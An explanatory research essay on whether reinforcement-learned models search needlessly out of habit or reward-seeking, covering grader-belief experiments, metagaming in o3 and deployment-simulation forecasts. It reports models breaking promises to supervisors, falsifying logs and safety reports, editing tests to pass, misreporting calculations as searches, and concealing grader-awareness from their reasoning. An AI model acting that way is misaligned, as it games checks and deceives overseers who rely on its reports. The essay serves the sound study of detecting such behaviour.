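*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) argues that a model doesn't necessarily come to want reward just because training reinforces whatever earned it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

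Turner imagines a person who trains an AI to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the tidying, such as "if there is trash in front of me, grab it". The AI may later learn that the button changes its behaviour. But thoughts about getting the button pressed did not contribute to its earlier successes, so training never strengthened them, and the AI has no particular motive to press the button itself.

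If an early agent happened to think "if tidying leads to reward, then tidy", training would strengthen that thought. But Turner argues that in a blue room, the agent might equally think "if tidying leads to a blue wall, then tidy". Unless there is a reason to expect the first thought more than the second, this doesn't show that training would teach the agent to seek reward.

Another objection is that developers select agents for high reward, so they should get agents that aim at it. Turner points to evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also favours whatever always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selection favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned something other than the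 reward and ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Turner's argument implies that a history of reward for web searches is no evidence that the model wants reward, because that history would explain a habit just as well. However, the argument shows only that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, and Turner leaves open several ways it could arise.

A model could learn to seek reward if it already reasons about reward. Turner accepts that if an agent acts because it expects reward, and the reward arrives, training will strengthen that way of deciding. Turner also notes that pretraining on text changes the starting point in ways the essay doesn't analyse. Chat models, for example, are trained on text about graders and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. If a model writes in its reasoning that the grader probably checks for sources, then searches and answers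 correctly, GRPO would make both the sentence about the grader and the search more likely.

Training on varied tasks may also favour reward-seeking, because a rule such as "work out what the grader wants" helps with mazes, sonnets and trivia questions, while a rule for tidying up helps only with tidying. Turner concedes that a broad set of tasks could strengthen thinking about reward in this way, but adds that such training selects just as strongly for simply doing the rewarded activities.

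Some researchers reject the essay's conclusion. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments that would settle when this is true. Part of the dispute is about what "target" refers to. An algorithm such as GRPO is built to raise reward, but the policy it produces may or may not choose actions in order to get reward. Turner later said the essay applies only to methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO. GRPO belongs to the same family, so the argument applies to the search models discussed here.

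Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris address this question with their behavioural selection model. In a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen describes three "cognitive patterns" that would be good at causing their own survival in training. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or something close to it, such as reward. Schemers want long-term power and seek selection as a means to it. Kludges are bundles of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering the user or passing particular tests.

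In the ideal case, all three behave identically during training, because each does whatever training selects for, but their behaviour diverges afterwards. A model that searches because of a kludge will probably keep searching wherever the questions look familiar, while a fitness-seeker will change its behaviour when it expects different things to be rewarded. Mallen warns that this account leaves out important influences, including an AI's own reflection on its motives, which might be the main one.

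Neither Turner nor Mallen settles how common reward-seeking is. Together they give a good reason to look at situations where the motives lead to different behaviour, rather than infer a motive from how often a model searches.

### What if the model expects no reward?

Ordinary conversations with users seem to help distinguish habit from reward seeking, because they earn the model no reward. A model that searches only to earn reward from a grader has no reason to search when it expects no grader. Needless searches in these conversations are therefore evidence of habit rather than reward seeking, once researchers have ruled out misjudgement and obedience.

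The goblin case looks like habit for the same reason, since the mentions spread beyond the prompt under which OpenAI had rewarded them.

The inference fails if the model believes that something is always grading it. A reward-seeking model responds to the reward it expects, and it can be wrong about whether it is in training. It may also expect a monitor to watch its conversations after release. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) counts such monitors as graders and defines reward-seeking broadly enough to include trying to satisfy them.

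Another weakness is that a reward-seeking model with no reason to search may still do so if it expects no penalty. It could be indifferent to whether it searches, and its choice might then depend on habit. The retrained Search-R1 models that kept querying an empty search engine were in a similar position.

A reward-seeking model that expected to be graded only on whether its answer was correct would gain nothing by looking up an answer it already knew. It would search only if it believed that its grader also rewarded sources, effort or the search itself. Whether that belief is correct depends on how the model was trained.

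### Why not read the model's reasoning?

Many chat models reason in text before they reply, and this text might show why a model searched. If a model wrote "the grader will want a source" before looking up *Hamlet*, that would seem to be evidence that it was seeking reward.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, give reasons for doubting such evidence. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as hidden tests or a monitor. They studied part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make its reasoning model o3 more capable, before any safety training. Metagaming increased on difficult engineering tasks and on tests of the model's honesty and safety. Longer reasoning can't explain the whole increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed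 about the same.

The increase suggests that reinforcement learning encourages models to think about graders, but it doesn't show that those thoughts control what models do. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, its reasoning covered a growing range of ideas about oversight and reward during training, but the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it had started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that you can't tell why the model misbehaved just by reading its reasoning.

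The model's vocabulary is also unreliable evidence of its motives. Late in training, it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight. A sentence about getting a good score might express a wish for reward or just refer to doing the task well.

A model that doesn't mention the grader in its reasoning may still be seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues ran tests designed to bring out reward-seeking in an early and a late checkpoint of o3 (copies of the model saved partway through training). The two checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts the model took such actions without mentioning the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading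 the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where the model never wrote about it.

Later training can remove the written evidence of a model's reasons. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in a test about falsifying logs fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing its reasons down.

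They also looked for metagaming after release and confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT turns. The model showed no awareness of being in deployment in any of the confirmed cases. A model that thinks about graders without realising that it is talking to a real user may well expect a reward, which affects what we can infer from unrewarded conversations.

Calculator hacking is harder to interpret for the same reasons. Even if OpenAI found avoiding citations stated as a motive in the model's reasoning, that would be a useful lead but would not prove that the motive caused the behaviour.

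### How animal researchers separate habits from goals

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with animals. A rat trained to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press. In the standard test, called outcome devaluation, researchers make the food unattractive after training and see whether the rat still presses.

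In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), Manusky, Green and colleagues trained 27 mice to press a lever for a drink flavoured with chocolate or vanilla. After the same early training, one group trained for two more days and the other for seven. On the final schedule, a press produced a drink only after an unpredictable wait that averaged 30 seconds.

Each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to a drink before each test. Before one test, the drink was the flavour it had been working for, and before another it was the other flavour. Both drinks made the mouse less hungry, but only the first specifically reduced the value of the reward it had earned with the lever. In each test, the researchers then gave the mouse the lever for ten minutes without any rewards.

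The briefly trained mice pressed less after filling up on their own flavour, so their pressing depended on how much they wanted the drink. The mice trained for longer pressed about as much in both tests, so by this standard they had formed a habit.

A separate test reversed the rule so that pressing delayed the reward. The drink now arrived every 20 seconds by itself, but a press restarted the clock. Mice with longer training pressed more than the others and received fewer drinks.

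The ten-minute test must be run without rewards. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review of such studies, explains that presenting the reward would allow new learning. A mouse that tasted the unwanted drink after each press might stop pressing because of that experience, even if it had begun the test with a habit. Similarly, a language model must no longer be updated once the test begins. The retrained Search-R1 models stopped using a search engine that returned random documents, but training had changed them along the way, so their stopping doesn't show whether they had been following a habit.

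Longer training doesn't always produce habits. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits the psychologist Adams with first finding that, after extended training, animals keep performing an action even when its outcome has been devalued, which many later studies repeated. But the review of habitual action describes many other studies in which behaviour stayed sensitive to its outcome after long training. The evidence in people is weaker still. In one of the experiments in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, participants cut back a response by 74% on average when its outcome no longer mattered and by 2% when it still did, and longer training made no significant difference. Knowing how much search training a model has had is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it searches out of habit.

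A failed devaluation can also look exactly like a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests this may have happened in earlier experiments in which people ate a food until they were supposedly tired of it, then kept working for more. Some participants might still have wanted the food or planned to eat it later. A new experiment with 107 students used money instead and made the devalued outcome a financial loss. Far fewer participants now showed habit-like behaviour, and it was more common among those for whom the devaluation had worked badly.

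A language model that keeps searching after researchers try to change its beliefs may be searching out of habit, or it may never have adopted the new belief.

If a behaviour persists after its outcome is devalued, that rules out pursuit of the outcome as the explanation, but it doesn't establish that a stimulus controls the behaviour. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, therefore looked for direct evidence of stimulus control. (This is the psychologist K. M. Turner, not Alex Turner.) They taught rats two responses, each tied to its own signal but earning the same reward. The rats still matched each response to its signal when their behaviour was insensitive to devaluation. Yang and colleagues' experiment provides evidence of stimulus control for web searches, because adding an irrelevant cue to a mathematics problem made their model search.

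### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, change a model's beliefs about what the grader prefers and measure how much its behaviour depends on them. They use this method because a language model, unlike an animal, can't be fed until it loses interest in reward.

This is more like the reversed rule for the mice than the free drinks, because it changes which behaviour appears to earn the reward without changing the reward's value. Either way, the behaviour should change if it is aimed at the reward and persist if it is a habit.

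Writing the new belief into the prompt would be simpler, but models distrust such statements. In one case that Højmark and colleagues report, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's stated preference and the user's as a test, and submitted the code that the user would prefer. A model can also read a line about its grader as an instruction, so if it stopped searching after reading that the grader penalises searches, it might simply be complying.

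The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks written as if a claim were true. Each set contained about 4,600 documents describing what a grader or another party prefers. The documents never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, because the trained model might then have copied the behaviour regardless of what the grader preferred.

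Teaching a model only one belief about what its grader likes would not have been enough to show why its behaviour changed. If a model learns that its grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and then uses more of them, it may be doing so to please the grader. It may also have inferred that users like them too, which the researchers call belief transfer. In their early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and started using them.

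To prevent this, Højmark and colleagues set two parties against each other. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader prefers list comprehensions while users prefer explicit loops, which do the same job in more lines. They trained another copy to believe the reverse. Then they compared how often each copy used list comprehensions:

grader gap = R(grader for, users against) − R(grader against, users for)

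R is the share of responses that use list comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 70% of responses and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both the grader and users, however often it uses list comprehensions, and negative for a model that favours what users want. Reading thousands of documents about list comprehensions may have a general effect, but it should be similar in both copies, so the subtraction removes most of it.

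For their main results, the researchers use differences in log-odds because subtracting percentages can make a large change look small. A rise from 90% to 99% is nine percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by eleven.

### The gap grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 training run, again without safety training. They used three choices of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. European law served as a control, since it should have little influence on how a model writes code. Testing every pair of parties in both directions took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

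Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party opposed it. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If the late checkpoints had merely been better at learning from documents, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's gap was clear on short Python problems but mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

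The researchers then tested a moral choice, in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain tool but can finish its coding task only by using it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
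|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

*Log-odds calculated from the rounded percentages.*

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed little, while learning that it rewards honesty removed most of the promise-breaking. A fixed habit of finishing tasks no matter what would be hard to square with this result, since a habit should have persisted after the model's belief changed. In a similar test about falsifying safety reports, the difference between the two beliefs had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

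This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it predicts its grader will reward. It comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and from checkpoints that OpenAI never released in that form. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can seek reward in one setting and not in another. A model might tailor its output to the grader when it writes code, where tests often determine the score, and search the web out of habit when it answers trivia questions.

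### Does the method measure what it should?

Researchers can't look up a model's true motive to check the result, so Højmark and colleagues built models whose motives they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the training had not fully removed that preference.

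A more independent check used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded for code that passed automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the cheating more strongly, which fits its larger rise.

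The documents never mentioned editing tests, which has nothing to do with quotation marks or loops. So training that rewarded one kind of cheating seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more attentive to its grader in general. But reward hacking doesn't require such attention. In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could learn a narrow rule to skip difficult tests without ever considering what the grader will reward.

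A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked, and the models often failed to recall the new beliefs during more complex tasks. With an unfamiliar model, a gap near zero might mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents had no effect. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues identified the same problem with people who were still hungry.

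### A version of the test for web searches

Højmark and colleagues tested coding style and honesty, but not searching. In the comments on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a LessWrong forum post about the study, one of the researchers wrote that the technique should work for other dispositions but that they had not explored this much.

Researchers could run a search version with two checkpoints of the same model, one from before reinforcement learning on search tasks and one from after. They would train two copies of each checkpoint. One copy would learn that graders favour answers that follow a web search, while users prefer a direct answer when the model already knows it. The other would learn the reverse.

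Each copy would then answer questions it had got right in all ten attempts without tools, the standard Cheng and colleagues used. Researchers would have to repeat those attempts after the document training, because that training might change what a copy knows. The prompt would offer a search tool without asking the model to use it, and researchers would not train either copy further during the test. The gap would be the difference between the two copies' search rates.

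| Invented result | Searches: grader for, users against | Searches: grader against, users for | Gap | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before search training | 12% | 10% | 2 points | Little needless searching |
| After training, result A | 61% | 59% | 2 points | Habit or misjudgement |
| After training, result B | 85% | 25% | 60 points | Mostly reward-seeking |

In result A, training has made needless searches far more common, but the model's beliefs about its grader hardly affect them. Putting the answers in the prompt would help separate the two remaining explanations. If the model then stopped searching, it had probably been searching because it doubted its memory. If it kept searching, habit would be the better explanation, and a test with an irrelevant cue like those in Yang and colleagues' experiment could provide the positive evidence that Turner and Balleine ask for.

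In result B, most of the searching depends on what the model thinks the grader wants. The 25% that remains when the grader disapproves might come from habit or doubt instead.

Result A would be convincing only if the documents had worked. Researchers could ask each copy what its grader prefers, but a model may state a belief without acting on it. They would therefore also need to test a model trained to please its grader. If that model showed a large gap on the same questions and the search-trained model did not, it would be much less likely that Result A arose because the documents had failed.

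Another pair of copies could more closely match the experiment in which Manusky and colleagues gave mice free drinks. One copy would learn that nobody scores conversations with users, and the other that a grader scores all of them. If only the second copy searched for who wrote *Hamlet*, the model would be searching to get a good score from the grader. If both did, the belief that it is always being graded could not explain its searches in ordinary conversations.

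## How can such behaviour be found before release?

Tests of a model's motives start from a behaviour researchers already know about, so a developer preparing a release first has to notice that the new model has picked up a habit.

Ordinary safety tests are poorly suited to finding such behaviour. Developers write the prompts by hand, generate them with a model, or pick them from past conversations because they are difficult, dangerous or adversarial. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so they can show whether a new model repeats an old failure. But OpenAI knew of no earlier model that had used the browser as a calculator, so it had no such conversations to include.

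Calculator hacking also occurs on everyday questions, which a set of hard prompts leaves out. It is rare enough that, at GPT-5.4's eventual rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns, 1,000 ordinary prompts would have only a 30% chance of producing at least one case.

Models can also recognise many tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own earlier work came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Recognising tests matters most if a model seeks reward, because it might search less on a test if it expected the grader to penalise unnecessary searches.

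### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a method that uses people's real questions instead. Williams and colleagues set it out in five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
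2. The new model writes the next reply in an environment that imitates the real product, including its tools.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes a grader for each. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast of the real rate.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

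Suppose someone asked GPT-5 for 18% of 2,450 in October 2025. Before releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI could have deleted GPT-5's reply and had GPT-5.1 answer instead. If GPT-5.1 did the calculation in the browser and presented it as a search, the test would have revealed the habit even though GPT-5 never had it.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the figure for real ones, which suggests the simulations were realistic. The method simulates only one reply per conversation, but early trials with more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

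The study didn't track needless searching, but OpenAI says the method could estimate any property of a model's behaviour. A developer could generate each reply with and without the search tool, as the benchmarks do, to measure needless searching on the questions people actually ask.

### Would it have caught calculator hacking?

Williams and colleagues applied the audit to a simulation of GPT-5.1's deployment and concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release. They call this limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is. In OpenAI's charts, calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, so it was probably the easiest to find. The researchers also already knew it existed.

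The simulation was much worse at forecasting how often the behaviour would happen. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, which was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for any category. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of 3.2.

An error this large also weakens the audit. At a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, a simulation of 200,000 conversations would contain only three or four cases. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the auditor could easily have missed it.

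OpenAI included calculator hacking in an early version of the simulation, which it ran before releasing GPT-5.4. The system card cited the simulation's estimates as a further sign that the release was unlikely to bring very significant increases in misaligned behaviour, but calculator hacking then more than tripled.

### Where the error came from

A forecast can fail because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own deployment. That gave them three rates to compare:

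- **Forecast:** GPT-5.4 in the simulation, answering conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment
- **Rerun:** GPT-5.4 in the simulation, answering conversations from its own deployment
- **Real rate:** GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT

The forecast and the rerun differ only in the conversations, while the rerun and the real rate differ only in the environment. The total error is therefore the product of two factors:

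real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rerun) × (rerun ÷ forecast)

If the rerun had given 3 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, the environment would account for a factor of about 12 (35.2 ÷ 3) and the conversations for a factor of about 1.8 (3 ÷ 1.7).

Williams and colleagues report that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the error for calculator hacking, and the environment accounts for the remaining factor of at least 8.

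This is good evidence that the environment was the main cause, but it doesn't identify what was wrong with it. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was generating replies through a different software pipeline from the one ChatGPT uses, which OpenAI has since corrected. Web search is also hard to reproduce because its results keep changing. No published test of either explanation changes one part of the environment and measures calculator hacking again.

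For coding agents, OpenAI has tried replacing live tools with a second language model that writes what each tool would have returned. To test the realism of this simulation, OpenAI gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. At first the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the second model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool calls and read-only network services. Guessing would give 50%. A database of past queries and results might also make simulated web searches more realistic, but this experiment used OpenAI employees' coding tasks, not ChatGPT's browser.

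### Were the forecasts better than a simple guess?

The table compares the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the guess that nothing would change from GPT-5.2.

| Category | Forecast | Real rate | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
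| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× | 1.0× |
| Claimed experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2× | 1.4× |
| Confirmation hacking | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |

*Rates per 100,000 assistant turns. An error of 1.0× is a correct forecast to one decimal place. Errors calculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues give.*

The forecast for lying about tools was almost exactly right, even though the rate of such lying had also tripled. So whatever made the forecast for calculator hacking wrong didn't affect the forecasts for all misbehaviour involving tools.

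Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result:

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of sampled turns and K is the number that the grader flagged. Lower scores are better. The forecasts scored better than the simple guess in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis. Excluding calculator hacking would remove almost nine-tenths of the gap, but the forecasts would still score slightly worse.

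The simulation did better where behaviour had changed most. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer than the simple guess that rates would not change. It was closer in three of the other nine. Developers mainly need warning of large changes, which a guess of no change cannot give.

The simulation was also better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. For large changes, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. But all of these cases involved disallowed content, such as hate or violence, because Challenging Prompts has no categories for deception or tool use. Across all forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the median error was a factor of 1.5.

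OpenAI registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts in the main analysis on 20 April 2026, after the model's release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It had registered a first set on 6 March, then improved the simulation after the launch. The first forecasts were also no more accurate than assuming no change.

OpenAI has since changed how it reports forecasts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would largely cancel out. For example, if an unrealistic browser made both models misuse it at a tenth of the real rate, the comparison could still show that the rate had tripled. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. The fifth step works only if a developer keeps its measurements comparable between releases.

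### What can outsiders do?

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

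The resulting estimates differed from the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is accurate enough to rank models roughly, but not to separate models with similar rates.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) included two more models and found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because the grader can't tell from a confident reply that the model was uncertain.

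Without the reasoning, the grader could still see the tool calls. This should help it detect calculator hacking, where the call contains the sum and the reply gives a false account of it. But neither study gives a separate figure for how well graders detect calculator hacking without the reasoning.

The results for calculator hacking are mixed. With GPT-5.1, Sheahan and Carroll found calculator hacking in WildChat conversations at about the same rate as in ChatGPT, although the original conversations came from models that could not have shown it. But it is one of six categories they consider closest to agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, and errors for this group were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat contains few such tasks, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

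An outside test would also be less realistic than these results suggest. Sheahan and Carroll generated the replies with OpenAI's own safety-testing system, whereas an outsider would have to use the API and supply instructions and a search tool. Such differences could matter a great deal for searching, since the environment caused most of the error in the calculator hacking forecast.

Public conversations make it possible to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The judge had no specific instructions about searches, but another team could use the same prompts to compare needless searching by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models. That team would need to give each model an equivalent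 search tool, then ask every question again without it.

### Auditing the reward

OpenAI's graders for misaligned behaviour rely on the model's reasoning, which may become less informative. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and calls for auditing techniques that examine more than the reasoning.

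Developers can examine the reward instead of the model, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins to its Nerdy reward. They compare the scores of training rollouts that show a suspect behaviour with those of rollouts for the same task that don't.

For web searches, a developer would compare rollouts that searched with rollouts that answered the same question directly. The comparison has to take account of whether the answers were right, because a search that finds a missing fact deserves its higher score. The most revealing questions are therefore those the model can answer from memory, with only the correct rollouts included. These invented scores from a reward model show the difference:

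| Rollouts compared | Average score with search | Average score without search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure questions, all rollouts | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Easy questions, correct rollouts only | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The gap of 0.25 may be entirely legitimate, because searching helps the model answer obscure questions. The gap of 0.05 is more suspicious, because the answers were right with or without a search. The reward model may be rewarding the search itself, or something that tends to come with it, such as links or a longer reply.

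Even a gap this small can have a large effect under GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two rollouts search and score 0.95, while two answer directly and score 0.90. The mean is 0.925 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the searching rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. In the earlier example with four rollouts, right answers also got +1 and wrong answers −1.

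To find out whether the reward model favours the search itself, developers could copy each rollout, remove the search and its results from the copy, leave the answer unchanged, and score both versions. The edited version must still read naturally, or the reward model might give it a lower score for being incoherent.

The same approach could test whether calculator hacking began as reward hacking. OpenAI could take rollouts in which the model did a sum in the browser and presented it as a search, then edit copies so that the reply says it was a calculation. If a reward used to train GPT-5.1 consistently scored the misleading version higher, that would supply evidence missing from OpenAI's account. Only OpenAI has the rewards and rollouts needed for this test.

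Developers can run a reward audit before training begins, using rollouts from an earlier model, so it could expose a faulty reward before the habit forms. But they need to know which behaviour to check, and they may first notice it through a simulated deployment or a user complaint.

A reward can also pass an audit and still lead to needless searches. A pure outcome reward would score correct rollouts on easy questions the same whether or not the model searched, but the model might still carry over a habit of searching from harder questions.

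## What reduces unnecessary searching?

Developers can discourage needless searches by subtracting a small cost from the reward for each one:

reward = correctness − cost × number of searches

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the average reward for two kinds of question when each search lowers the reward by 0.1.

| Question | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with one search | Reward without search | Reward with one search |
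|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

*An invented example.*

Searching gets a higher reward than answering directly only on the hard questions. A search increases the reward when it raises accuracy by more than the 0.1 penalty for each search. A second search must therefore raise accuracy by more than 0.1 above the level reached after the first.

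The right penalty for each search depends on what a correct answer is worth. At $5 per 1,000 searches, one search costs half a cent, so a penalty of 0.1 implies that a correct answer is worth five cents. That is far too little where a mistake could do serious harm.

The search penalty also works only if the model can tell easy questions from hard ones. Suppose 60% of questions are easy and 40% are hard, and the model can't distinguish them. Searching then adds an average of 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.172 to its accuracy. This is more than the penalty of 0.1, so the model does best by searching every time, even though many of the searches on easy questions are needless.

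A fixed penalty for searching can also do harm under GRPO. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and four rollouts all answer correctly, three of them after a search. The searching rollouts score 0.9 and the other scores 1, which gives advantages of about −0.58 and +1.73, so training discourages the needless searches, as intended. But if the same three rollouts search and all four answer wrongly, the scores are −0.1 and 0, and the advantages are the same. Training then discourages searching on questions that are still too hard for the model, where it may most need to learn to search well. Lowering the penalty to 0.01 wouldn't help in such a group, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the change.

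*SAAS* (May 2026) reports that a fixed penalty on searches sharply reduced their number, but that accuracy stayed below that of a model trained on outcome reward alone and training collapsed around step 250.

### Two early methods

In May 2025, Sha and colleagues introduced SEM, which makes the reward for searching depend on whether the model already had the answer. Half the training questions came from MuSiQue, where the model usually needs a search, and half from the exam questions in MMLU, where it usually doesn't. The model had to write a first answer before it could search.

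| First answer | Next step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Stops | Score of the first answer |
| Good | Searches anyway | 0 |
| Poor | Stops | 0 |
| Poor | Searches and answers again | Score of the second answer |

The score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. A first answer counts as good if its score reaches a set threshold. Badly formatted responses receive no reward.

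Sha and colleagues compared SEM with ReSearch, the method behind the model that looked up the principle of addition. These are their results for the 14B model:

| Test set | Searched: ReSearch | Searched: SEM | Accuracy: ReSearch | Accuracy: SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 100% | 97.1% | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 98.8% | 33.3% | 40.4% |
| MMLU | 31.4% | 0.1% | 75.2% | 75.6% |
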